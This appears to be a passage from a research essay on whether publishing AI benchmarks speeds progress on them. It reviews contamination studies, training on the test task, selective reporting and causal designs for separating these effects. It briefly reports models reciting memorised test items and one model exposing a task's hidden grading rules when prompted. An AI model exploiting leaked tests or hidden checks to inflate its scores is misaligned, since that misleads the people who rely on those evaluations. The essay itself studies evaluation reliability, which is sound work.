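Lewis has a more basic objection. He doubts that all benchmarks share the same S-shape, apart from shifting and stretching. He considers the choice of which S-shape to use fairly minor, since it would leave the broad trend much the same. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, for instance, going from 27% to 50% counts as the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 95%. The fit requires the same equivalence, suitably stretched, for coding, geography and creative writing, and he sees no good reason to expect this.

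Without a common shape, the scores can rank models but can't measure the gaps between them. Anyone could stretch one part of the capability scale and compress another, and the data would fit just as well. Epoch AI says the scale is linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. Lewis compares this to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 because the scale's designers made it so. If he is right, the steady growth of 0.55 units a year results partly from the assumptions.

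Lewis's objection is less damaging to claims about saturation times than to claims about whether progress was steady. Suppose the best model one June scores 10% on a benchmark, and the best model in June two years later scores 90%. The climb took two years no matter how we stretch the capability scale between those models. But a different scale could turn a constant pace into an acceleration or a slowdown.

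Progress may have accelerated. Ho and colleagues looked for a break in the trend and found one in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. For a benchmark with a slope of 4, this would shorten the time needed to climb from 10% to 90% from 3.1 years to 1.6. The evidence for the break isn't strong. The increase fell just short of the twofold threshold they had set, and on simulated data with no acceleration, their method still detected one 38% of the time on average.

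Lewis suggests that some or all of the acceleration comes from the benchmarks themselves. He estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, which he thinks could reflect the shift towards tasks that suit reasoning models, though he calls the evidence "far from conclusive". If general progress stayed the same, slopes that steep would cut the time scores take to rise from low to saturated by a third. Saturation could therefore have become faster either because AI in general sped up or because newer benchmarks cover a narrower range of capability. Neither explanation requires that releasing a benchmark speeds progress on it, but such an effect could also make the newer slopes look steeper.

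### A release effect can hide in the slope

The formula has no term for the release of a benchmark, so any effect of release is absorbed into the fitted values of the other terms. Suppose a benchmark's true slope, α, is 4 and that, once it is public, developers' work on its tasks adds 0.55 units a year of skill at those tasks, on top of 0.55 units of general progress. Then α(C − D) rises by 4.4 a year instead of 2.2, the same rise that a slope of 8 would produce with no targeted work. If nearly all the scores come from models that appeared after the benchmark, the fitted slope will be close to 8, and a researcher may conclude that the tasks were all of similar difficulty.

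Rising scores on one benchmark therefore can't show whether difficulty selection or targeted work was responsible. Backfilling, which means testing older models on the new benchmark, would help because a researcher could then compare how fast scores rose before and after the release. If they rose faster after it, the change would be hard to attribute to the spread of difficulty, since all the models faced the same tasks.

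General capability may also depend on benchmarks. The figure of 0.55 units a year comes from a period when developers had dozens of benchmarks to compete on, and growth might have been slower without them. The selection argument is about single releases, so it doesn't rule this out. Ho and colleagues did compare benchmarks that developers report with ones they don't, and found a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

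Difficulty selection can explain why scores on a benchmark start low, climb steeply and soon saturate, but not why AI systems become more capable. It also can't explain why some developers' models do much better on a particular test than their general capability would predict. On SWE-bench Verified, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. All the models faced the same tasks on each benchmark, so task difficulty can't account for this reversal. Ho and colleagues take it as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

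Targeted effort could partly explain differences like this. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median correlation between a benchmark and the capability index is 0.90, but the lowest is 0.46, so general capability predicts some benchmarks much better than others. But the effort need not be a response to a benchmark's release. Anthropic may have worked on code because customers pay for it, and might have done so even if nobody had published SWE-bench.

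## The view that releases raise scores more than ability

Benchmark-specific fitting made up 12 of the 70 points gained in the invented spreadsheet example, but some researchers suspect that its share is often much larger on real benchmarks. When a benchmark is public, such fitting can result from test items contaminating the training data, or from developers training on the test task, repeatedly using the test to choose between model versions, or reporting results selectively.

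### How a score can outrun an ability

Contamination is the crudest of these. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, gave Baidu's model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base a few solved problems from the programming benchmark HumanEval and one more to solve, then let it keep writing. The model wrote out the benchmark's next problems in order, with the official solutions and a typing error ("examble") from the original. Over the whole experiment, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval's problems and their solutions, none of which were in the prompt.

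The same model could recite 80.1% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, with their final answers. When Qin and colleagues marked all of these wrong, its score fell by 74 points, from 91.21% to 17.21%. This means that in its ordinary run the model got about 6% of the test's questions wrong even though it could recite them with their answers. The 74-point drop overstates what the detected leak contributed, since the model could presumably have solved many of those problems anyway.

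Benchmarks can leak their grading rules as well as their answers. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and its hidden tests check vocal ranges that the task never mentions. When the researchers got Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, the list included all four ranges. The model could have guessed them, since vocal ranges are fairly conventional. But an automatic judge found hidden rules in the model's ordinary attempts at 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

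Developers can train a model on the test task without using leaked items. For example, the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of its pretraining data to look more like question answering, according to Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Researchers disagree about where contamination ends and this practice begins. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts training on one random half of a benchmark and testing on the other as "domain-level contamination". Qin and colleagues would call this "benchmaxxing" and reserve "benchleaking" for training on the test items themselves. Two papers could therefore report very different amounts of contamination in the same model.

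Repeated selection means trying many versions of a model and keeping whichever scores best. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of pretraining data partly this way, using benchmark scores from extensive trials. Some of the winner's advantage will be luck. Suppose 20 equally skilled versions each have a 50% chance of solving any of 500 tasks. If their mistakes were independent, the best version would score about 54% on average, but would average 50% on a fresh test. Real versions of one model share many mistakes, so luck should raise the best score by less. They also differ in skill, so selection can bring real improvement too.

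Selective reporting changes which results people see without changing the model. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes how developers typically choose which rival models to compare with theirs, rerun the tests on those rivals themselves, and decide which benchmarks to publish. According to *GardenBench* (2026), outside researchers have sometimes reported lower scores for a model than its developers did. Developers may also use different test questions. The developers of RACKA, a Hungarian language model, scored it on the public validation questions of a benchmark called HuLU, whereas the official leaderboard uses a held-out test set. *Made in Hungary* (2026) points out that they disclosed this only in a table caption and that their figures therefore can't be compared with published results. Each new benchmark gives developers another result to publish or leave out,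 so a release can make published results look better even if nobody trains for the benchmark.

### Newer and older models at equal compute

The most thorough study of training on the test task is the one by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. They tested 56 base models, which are language models before the further training that turns them into assistants. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The researchers divided them into those from before November 2023 and those from after it, and compared the groups at equal pretraining compute:

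compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words or fragments of words that a model processes. By this formula, Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, used about as much compute as Llama 2 70B, a much larger model trained on 2 trillion.

They then fitted the following equation to the scores on MMLU and GSM8K:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is compute, r is the score from random guessing, and c is the compute at which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Developers seemed to have become much better at turning compute into ability.

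Next, the researchers fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data, giving each a short extra round of training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths examples. Each model went through the data three times. Afterwards, the two groups differed by only about half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models had improved a lot, in some cases from chance level, while the newer ones had gained much less.

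Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the lead among older models by fine-tuning some copies and leaving others alone. The fine-tuned copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When the researchers then fine-tuned both sets, the difference disappeared again.

If these results are right, much of the apparent progress after November 2023 came from preparing models for the tasks. Newer models had clearly raised the best score available at a given level of compute, but the adjustment reduced that improvement to about a sixth of its original size.

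But equal scores after fine-tuning don't show that the newer models' lead was worthless. The older models may have caught up on GSM8K because training on 600,000 maths examples taught them a real skill that the newer ones already had. The method also assumes that task training after pretraining works much like task training during it, and that the researchers used enough data that adding more would have made little difference.

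### The same questions in a different format

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could separate knowledge from familiarity with the format on MMLU. In MMLU, the model normally sees four answers, labelled A to D, and picks one. Two other benchmarks, ARC (grade-school questions) and HellaSwag (common sense), also have four answers per question, but evaluators usually present them in a "cloze" format. The model sees only the question, and the evaluator calculates how likely the model is to continue with each answer and counts the most likely one as its choice.

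In the cloze format, newer and older models differed by about 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag, and neither difference was statistically significant. Rewriting the same questions in MMLU's style gave the newer models leads of 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning every model on the multiple-choice data, which came from other benchmarks, cut the differences to 1.4 and 0.9 points. Conversely, putting MMLU in the cloze format nearly eliminated the newer models' lead on it.

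Memorising more questions and answers would not easily explain why the newer models lead only on multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models do better on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple choice, and don't necessarily know more. People use MMLU mainly to test knowledge, so for that purpose this part of the gain comes from fitting the test's format. New four-option questions would not reveal this, because the newer models would have the same advantage on them.

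The adjustment worked less well on some harder benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Gap before fine-tuning (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition maths) | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The remaining gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 were still statistically significant. They may reflect real progress, or the practice data may have been a poor match for these benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers randomly removed six wrong options from each MMLU-Pro question, the gap after fine-tuning fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant.

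Task training can also change how much pretraining compute a model needs before its score starts to rise. Without task training, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at roughly 10²² operations. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about a twentieth of that. A developer could therefore raise a model's score above chance with a fairly small amount of extra training instead of a larger pretraining run.

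### Whether the timing fits a release

MMLU was released in 2020 and GSM8K in 2021, two or three years before November 2023. Nearly all of the older models came out after both benchmarks, so their developers could have trained for them too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues chose November 2023 because that was around when developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as including instruction data in pretraining. Moving the dividing line to September 2023 or January 2024 gave much the same results. The difference between older and newer models looks more like the result of a change in training practice than a prompt response to either release.

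The benchmarks may still have helped to cause that change. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, started a leaderboard that ranked open models on both tests, which would have rewarded task training. But developers also wanted models that could answer questions and follow instructions, and might have changed their training data for that reason alone. The study can't separate these motives.

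MMLU-Pro is a useful comparison because it came out in mid-2024, after developers had trained nearly all of the 56 models. Its release therefore can't explain why the newer models scored higher on it. Preparation for multiple-choice questions in general and real improvement are both possible explanations.

When the researchers split the models by language instead of by date, those trained on both English and Chinese led the mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning removed this lead as well. The two splits overlap, but not completely, so differences between developers may account for part of the apparent change over time.

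One could compare models whose training data ended before a benchmark came out with models whose data ended after. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried this with 12 models and 11 benchmarks, but for 9 of the benchmarks, none of the models had training data that ended before the release. In a larger set of 69 models, the few earlier models were too weak for a fair comparison. The estimated effect on GSM8K changed from positive to negative depending on how they weighted the questions.

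### An experiment with planted answers

An experimenter can avoid these problems by controlling what each model sees. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 small programming tasks, half in SQL and half in Python. Each task is missing one value, which the model chooses from four candidates. For example, the task might be to keep all records with a value of at least 3, 5, 7 or 9. The correct value depends on an arbitrary code attached to the task, and only a private list links the codes to the values. Programming skill doesn't help, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess, and gets about 25% right.

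Singh then trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an existing model, for Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. For each model and programming language, Singh trained one adapter on the answers to half of the tasks and a second on the answers to the other half. Every task therefore had one score from an adapter trained on its answer and one from an adapter that wasn't, so the difference between the two scores can't be due to the leaked tasks being easier.

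The primary estimates are the effects on the original tasks. Singh also measured the effect on a paraphrase of each task and on a version with the same structure but different names for the data fields:

| Gain from exposure (points) | Original task | Paraphrase | Renamed fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
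| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |
| Mean | 6.33 | 6.28 | 4.05 |

All twelve 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. This is good evidence that exposure to answers can raise a score, and that rewording the questions may not remove the benefit. But it isn't evidence that the models learned anything general, because the code and the correct value stay the same in all three versions of a task, and a model that remembers the link between them can use it in each one.

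The gains are also modest for such heavy exposure. If a model either remembers a value or guesses, a gain of 6.33 points means it remembered about 8% of the values, although each appeared 64 times in the training examples. Singh applied the adapters at only 28% to 44% of full strength, and a different strength could have changed the size of the effect.

These numbers are hard to apply to frontier models. Examples containing the planted answers made up between 8% and 19% of each adapter's training examples, whereas one copy of the test set of MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, contains about 1.4 million tokens, less than a ten-millionth of the data used to train Llama 3 8B. A capable model can also work out the answers to real benchmark questions, so leaking them would raise its score less. The experiment is probably a better guide to the later stages of training, where developers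 use much smaller datasets. Singh claims only to have measured the effect of this controlled exposure, not the average effect of contamination from the web.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) reproduced pretraining conditions more closely. They trained models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With 10 copies or fewer, models scored about the same as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped towards the maximum. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

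The studies probably got different results for reworded tasks because their designs differ. Singh's paraphrases keep the code that identifies the answer, whereas a model given a reworded MATH problem has to recognise it or solve it. Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model had only 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the problems without having trained on them. A frontier model might connect a reworded problem with a memorised solution. It might also need fewer copies of the test in its training data, since larger models in the experiment benefited more from the same number. But training on more fresh text weakened the effect, and frontier developers use a great deal of fresh text.

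### Legitimate preparation and the size of the effect

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training on the test task as cheating. They compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban the practice, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to prepare. The researchers would give every model the same task-specific training before comparing their scores.

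This defence is partly right. Better multiple-choice performance helps someone who uses a model to fill in forms or sort documents into categories, because a model that knows a fact but can't select it from a list is less useful for those tasks. But citing the same score as evidence that models know more is a problem. The skill also seems easy to acquire, since the older models caught up after a short round of fine-tuning. Developers usually adapt base models before deploying them, so a lead that disappears with adaptation may matter little in practice.

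Even leaked test items might teach a model something useful. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) added test sets to pretraining data and evaluated the models on both those tests and outside benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, contamination had a bigger effect on the leaked tests but not on the outside ones. After reinforcement learning, the results suggested that some of the benefit carried over to the outside benchmarks. The paper suggests this may have happened because the test items were high-quality data and used exactly the same prompt as the evaluation.

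Another reply is that an effect found in an experiment may be small in released models. A developer with plenty of good training data may have little to gain from a leak. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on a small dataset that included three copies of six benchmarks. It scored 53.3% on average, compared with 42.5% for a version trained on a similar amount of clean data. But a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples scored 61.2%.

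Xiao and Cheng looked for contamination by comparing scores on original and paraphrased questions. They found an effect of about 19 points in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, but a median effect of zero in 47 public models. This suggests that most of the public models had gained little from memorising exact wording. It doesn't rule out training on the test task, because paraphrasing keeps the multiple-choice format. The comparison could therefore miss the newer models' seven-point lead on MMLU entirely.

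## Study designs that could separate the three explanations

Researchers need an estimate of the underlying trend to distinguish between directed effort, difficulty selection and fitting. Epidemiologists and economists face the same problem when a government introduces a policy everywhere at once. They have developed several ways to estimate the trend, each of which makes a fair comparison only if a particular assumption holds.

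### Trends before and after release

An interrupted time series compares the trend in an outcome before a dated event with the trend after it. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) illustrates the design with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. It uses 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events and estimates that the ban reduced admissions by 11%.

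For a benchmark, the equation would be:

Y = β0 + β1T + β2X + β3(T − T0)X

Y is the best score at time T, T0 is the release date, and X is 0 before release and 1 after it. β1 is the underlying trend, β2 is a sudden jump at release, and β3 is a lasting change in the slope. The original tutorial used T instead of T − T0 in the last term, so β2 did not measure the jump at the event. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini corrected this in a 2020 corrigendum.

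Backfilling supplies the scores from before release. The key assumption is that their trend would have continued without the release. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what kind of change to look for, because choosing the best-fitting shape afterward makes it easier to mistake a chance fluctuation for an effect. Directed effort should produce a steeper slope after a delay, since developers need time to make practice data and train new models. Leaked answers could produce a jump when the first models trained on them come out.

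The assumption usually fails for raw scores. Take a benchmark with a slope of 4 in Ho and colleagues' logistic model, and let capability grow at their rate of 0.55 units a year with no release effect. If the best score is 5% at release, it was 0.6% a year earlier and will be 32% a year later. A straight line through the first two scores predicts only 9%, so researchers would wrongly attribute the other 23 points to the release. They can avoid this by fitting the trend to the log-odds of the score, ln(s / (1 − s)), which rise in a straight line under that model.

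Selecting questions for difficulty can also create a false jump in scores. Builders often screen questions against the best current models, and Phang and colleagues found that such filtering lowers the screening model's score most. These models are also among the last to come out before the benchmark, so the pre-release trend ends on scores that are too low, and the next model seems to improve more than it really did. Researchers should probably exclude the screening models from the analysis.

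Another problem is that there may be too little data. The Italian series had between 600 and 1,100 admissions every month, whereas a benchmark may have only a handful of leading models on each side of its release. Older models often score zero, which is almost no use for estimating a trend, and companies withdraw them from service. Going further back doesn't always help, because the pace may have changed, as it perhaps did in April 2024. Even with plenty of data, this design can't separate the effect of the release from the effects of anything else that happened in the same months.

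### An unreleased control

Difference-in-differences deals with such events by subtracting the change on a control:

effect = (released after − released before) − (control after − control before)

For example, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) estimates how ChatGPT's release affected posting on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, by comparing it with posting on four less affected platforms. This comparison cancels out weekly shocks common to all the platforms.

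*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out what the method requires. The two groups must be ones that would have changed by the same amount on average without the treatment (parallel trends), though they may start at different levels. The treatment must have no effect before it starts, and it must not affect the control group.

With benchmarks, the meaning of the estimate depends on how closely the control resembles the released test. In the invented spreadsheet example, the released test ended at 80%, a fresh test at 68% and the underlying trend at 50%. Suppose the builders had also written a second set of 500 spreadsheets and kept it secret. Any real skill that developers gained by aiming at the public set would also help on the secret set, so scores there would reach 68%. The difference between the two sets would include the 12 points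 of fitting but not the 18 points of targeted gain.

To capture both, the control must test an ability that work on spreadsheet errors doesn't improve but that would otherwise have progressed at the same pace. A comparison with this distant control would measure all 30 points, and subtracting the 12 points measured with the close twin would leave the targeted gain. But there is less reason to expect equal progress on a skill that has less in common with checking spreadsheets.

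If the builders kept no secret set, researchers can try to make one afterwards. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, did this for part of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They wrote new questions without help from language models and accepted the new set only after it passed four tests:

- Three models that predated TruthfulQA scored about the same on both sets.
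- A classifier trained to tell the sets apart was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.
- People who had to pick out the new question from a group of three succeeded 31.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.
- The questions in the new set were about as similar in meaning to one another as those in the original set.

Passing these tests doesn't prove that the sets match. One older model's scores on the two sets differed by 3.3 points, with a margin of 8.0 points, so Haimes and colleagues could have missed a difference in difficulty of several points. The older models were also so weak that the researchers raised their scores by giving them sample questions, a more helpful prompt and several guesses. They left out the questions that TruthfulQA's makers had filtered against a version of GPT-3, because they couldn't repeat the filtering now that the model is no longer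 available.

A study could also measure researchers' attention instead of scores, which would test the first step of the directed-effort explanation. Ochiai and Matsuo (2025), in *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact*, applied difference-in-differences to citations between research fields and found that deep learning had a significant effect on computer vision and language processing. A similar study could show that a benchmark drew researchers to a task, but not that systems mastered the task sooner.

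### Percentage points or log-odds

Even with a good control, the answer can depend on the scale. In this invented example, a released test goes from 10% to 45% while its control goes from 40% to 78%:

| | Before | After | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released test | 10% | 45% | +35 | +2.00 |
| Control | 40% | 78% | +38 | +1.67 |
| Difference | | | −3 | +0.33 |

The sign changes because the two scales give different estimates of what the released test's score would have been without the release. In raw scores, the control's rise of 38 points implies that the released test would have reached 48% anyway, so 45% looks like a small loss. In log-odds, the control's rise of 1.67 implies that it would have reached only 37%, so 45% is a gain of 8 points. The estimates differ because the released test started on the flat part of the S-curve, while the control passed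 through the steep middle.

Log-odds are suited to testing whether a release changed the pace of progress, because steady progress produces a steady rise on that scale. Percentage points are suited to measuring how many more tasks systems can do because of the release, and a researcher can still report the effect in points after estimating the missing trend in log-odds, as with the 8 points here. To measure how much sooner the ability arrived, the researcher has to convert the effect into time. With a slope of 4 and growth of 0.55 units a year, log-odds rise by 2.2 a year, so an effect of 0.33 equals just under two months of progress.

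But ordinary progress raises both tests' log-odds equally only if the tests have the same slope. If the released test has a slope of 5 and the control a slope of 4, ordinary progress would have raised the released test's log-odds by 2.09. That is slightly more than the actual rise of 2.00, so the estimated effect becomes negative again. A slope 20% steeper than the control's is enough to reduce the estimated effect to zero, and researchers can rarely estimate a new benchmark's slope that precisely.

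Scores from before release offer a partial check by showing whether the two tests used to move in parallel. Roth and colleagues caution that such checks often fail to detect real differences in trend. One alternative they describe is to assume the trends diverged no more after the treatment than they ever did before it. If the changes in log-odds had differed by at most 0.2 before release, the effect in the example would be between 0.13 and 0.53. If they had differed by up to 0.4, the effect could be zero.

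Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) show in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that parallel trends hold on every scale that keeps outcomes in the same order essentially only when treatment is as good as random, outcomes without treatment have a stable distribution over time, or the population is a mixture of a randomised part and a stable part. Benchmark scores are far from stable, so in practice this leaves random assignment.

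### A small test on OpenGameEval

In *OpenGameEval*, Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a difference-in-differences test on real benchmark tasks. Their benchmark, from the games company Roblox, measures how well AI agents build and change features in a game. Of its 84 core tasks, 46 came out in October 2025 and 38 in April 2026. The instructions and automatic checks are public for both groups, but the reference solutions are public only for the April tasks.

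The researchers ran 13 models 16 times on each task. They calculated each model's gap by subtracting its average score on the April tasks from its average on the October tasks. They then formed nine pairs of older and newer models from the same family, subtracted the older model's gap from the newer model's, and averaged the results within each family. The gap changed by +0.7 points for Claude, +2.9 for GPT, −1.6 for GLM and −5.8 for Gemini. The mean change across the four families was −1.0, with a 95% interval from −6.9 to +5.0.

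The result would be positive if newer models had improved more on the October tasks, which had been public for longer, and negative if they had improved more on the April tasks, which have public solutions. The data show neither pattern. Both groups of tasks are public, so the test can't estimate the overall effect of release. The effects of longer publication and public solutions could also cancel out. If each gave newer models an extra 5 points on the relevant tasks, the result would be zero. It would also be zero if contamination raised the scores of older and newer models equally.

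The test can detect only large differences, because it treats each of the four families as one observation. Judging by the width of the interval, the true difference would have to be about 8 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. Three of the families gained only about 6 points overall between generations, and Gemini gained almost nothing. Even if every family had gained 10 points on the April tasks and 2 on the October tasks, which is close to 6 overall, the test would have had a one-in-five chance of missing the 8-point difference.

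There are two other reasons to give the null result little weight. The April tasks had been public for less than four months when the runs ended in July 2026, so developers had little time to train on them. The calculation also uses percentage points, although the two groups differ in difficulty. Converting the group averages to log-odds would be an easy check. Converting results for single tasks is harder, because log-odds are undefined at 0% and 100%, and the model passed every time or failed every time in 54.7% of model-task pairs. In a separate analysis of task difficulty, Turkel and colleagues handled this by counting zero successes as half a success and zero failures as half a failure.

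### Staggered releases

Benchmarks come out at different times, so a benchmark that isn't public yet can act as a control for one that is. Researchers would wait until both are out, then backfill the later one by scoring models that predate its release. The key assumption is that scores on the two would have followed parallel trends without any release. An event that lifts all scores in one month would not look like a release effect, because a real effect should follow each benchmark's own release date.

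The usual regression for such data can go wrong by using already released benchmarks as controls, which Roth and colleagues call a "forbidden" comparison. Suppose ordinary progress adds 2.2 a year to the log-odds on two benchmarks, and release adds another 0.2 in the first year and 0.6 in the second, as developers build up practice data. Benchmark A is released a year before benchmark B. In B's first year, its log-odds rise by 2.4 while A's rise by 2.8. With A as the control, the estimated effect is −0.4, even though release sped up progress on both. Newer methods avoid this by using only benchmarks not yet released as controls.

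A harder problem is that benchmark builders choose their release dates and may publish a test just before models would have improved at its subject anyway. Release delays unrelated to AI progress, such as a slow legal review, would provide better evidence.

A related approach compares models trained before a benchmark's release with models trained after it. Xiao and Cheng got a stable result only for a benchmark from the middle of the period studied, where they could match the two groups on ability. The later models had about 28% higher odds of answering correctly than their ability predicted (a log-odds coefficient of 0.248). Either contamination or legitimate work on that kind of task could explain this.

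Researchers can also keep the model fixed and compare its performance on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) does this for GPT-4.1. The model's success rate was 74.4% for periods its training data might cover and 72.8% for later ones, a difference of 1.6 points with an interval from −5.3 to +8.5. The periods also differed in number of papers and possibly in difficulty, so the paper concludes that this interval cannot bound the causal effect of contamination.

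### Synthetic control

If no single benchmark makes a good control, a weighted average of several might. In the synthetic control method, researchers choose weights so that the average of the control benchmarks, called donors, tracks the target before its release. They then use that average to estimate the trend the target would have followed without the release. This works only if the release doesn't affect the donors and the earlier relationship between donors and target would have continued without it.

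*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) applies the method to the word "delve", whose use in speech rose after ChatGPT came out, using other words as donors. To see whether the rise could be chance, researchers can repeat the analysis on each donor as if it were the affected word. With only ten donors, the real case can at best rank first of eleven, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.09. One of the study's robustness checks had this limit. A study of a benchmark release could easily have as few donors.

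A new benchmark is also often harder than all the older ones, and then no average of their higher scores can match its low ones. Even when an average does match past scores, its weights may not carry over to later ones. *On the Assumptions of Synthetic Control Methods* (2021) uses simulations with nonlinear data to show that the estimates get worse for this reason as donors differ more from the target. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, warns that ignoring the context and the characteristics of the data can produce misleading estimates.

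Researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing donors. *Assessing the Sensitivity of Synthetic Control Treatment Effect Estimates to Misspecification Error* (2020) recommends that they state which donors they considered and how they selected from them. *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (2024) offers a more formal procedure, which predicts each donor's later values from its earlier ones and excludes donors for which the prediction fails. But predictions can also fail because of a general change in conditions, such as a sudden improvement across AI, which would make good donors look contaminated by spillover.

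### Random assignment

A benchmark builder with 1,000 tasks could publish 500 at random and withhold the rest. The two halves would be equally hard on average, so any later difference in scores beyond chance, on any scale, would come from publication. For a single model scoring near 50%, the margin for chance is about 6 points either way. Adjusting for how hard each task was for older models would narrow that margin.

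Singh's experiment with planted answers varied exposure in a similar way, but it required training models for the purpose. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) explains that such experiments are rare because retraining a model is expensive, and results from small models may not apply to large ones. Publishing half of the tasks avoids this cost because developers train their models anyway.

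However, any real skill that developers gain by aiming at the published half also raises scores on the withheld half, as it would on a close twin, so the experiment measures only fitting. Measuring directed effort would require randomising whole benchmarks. For example, a funder could commission 40 benchmarks on different skills, publish 20 chosen at random, and run every new model on all 40 for two years.

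The main difficulty would be that developers ignore most benchmarks. If they target only one in twenty, there is a 36% chance that they target none of the 20 published ones. The funder could restrict the experiment to subjects that developers care about, but the results would then apply only to those subjects. The withheld benchmarks also might not stay secret, because testing a company's model usually means sending the tasks to the company's servers.

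### Threats to every design

Spillover to the control can bias an estimate in either direction. If a release raises the target's score by 10 points and the same practice raises the control's score by 4, the estimate is 6. If developers instead neglect the control's subject and its score ends up 4 points lower than it would have been, the estimate is 14. Randomising whole benchmarks doesn't remove this problem, because the same companies work on all the skills.

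Developers who helped build a benchmark or got a private preview may start work on it before release, which usually makes the effect of the release look smaller. Researchers could measure progress from the date of first access, if the builders disclose it, or leave out the last few months before release.

Changes in measurement can look like progress. Italian hospitals, for example, had been adopting a new blood test for heart damage since 2000, which could have changed the number of coronary events they recorded. AI agents' scores similarly depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and time limit. If newer models run in a better harness than older ones did, part of the gain comes from the harness. Turkel and colleagues used the same harness for all 13 models, but counting timeouts as failures still lowered one model's score by 1.5 points, a larger change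 than their estimated effect of −1.0.

Few companies train leading models, and each company's models share data and methods. On OpenGameEval, 79% of the variation in estimated ability was between the four model families rather than within them, so the 13 models provide far fewer than 13 independent observations. The usual margins of error require many independent groups. Roth and colleagues describe alternatives for small numbers of groups, but these need further assumptions about how treatment was assigned or how errors are related.

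A general jump in AI capabilities can coincide with a benchmark's release. Comparing the benchmark with a control test removes the effect of that jump only if it affects both tests equally. Reasoning models, for example, brought larger gains in mathematics than in recalling facts, so a trivia test would be a poor control for a benchmark of proofs released at about the same time. Studying several benchmarks released on different dates would help, unless their builders were all responding to the same advance.

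### Simulating releases

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that no natural experiment keeps a set of benchmarks fixed while changing whether they are public. Their simulation does this with six AI companies that divide their budgets between research, safety and product over 40 monthly rounds. Either language models or simple rules make the decisions. Each company has six abilities, including coding and reasoning, and each of 13 benchmarks weights these abilities differently. Consumers, funders, a regulator and the media respond to the results.

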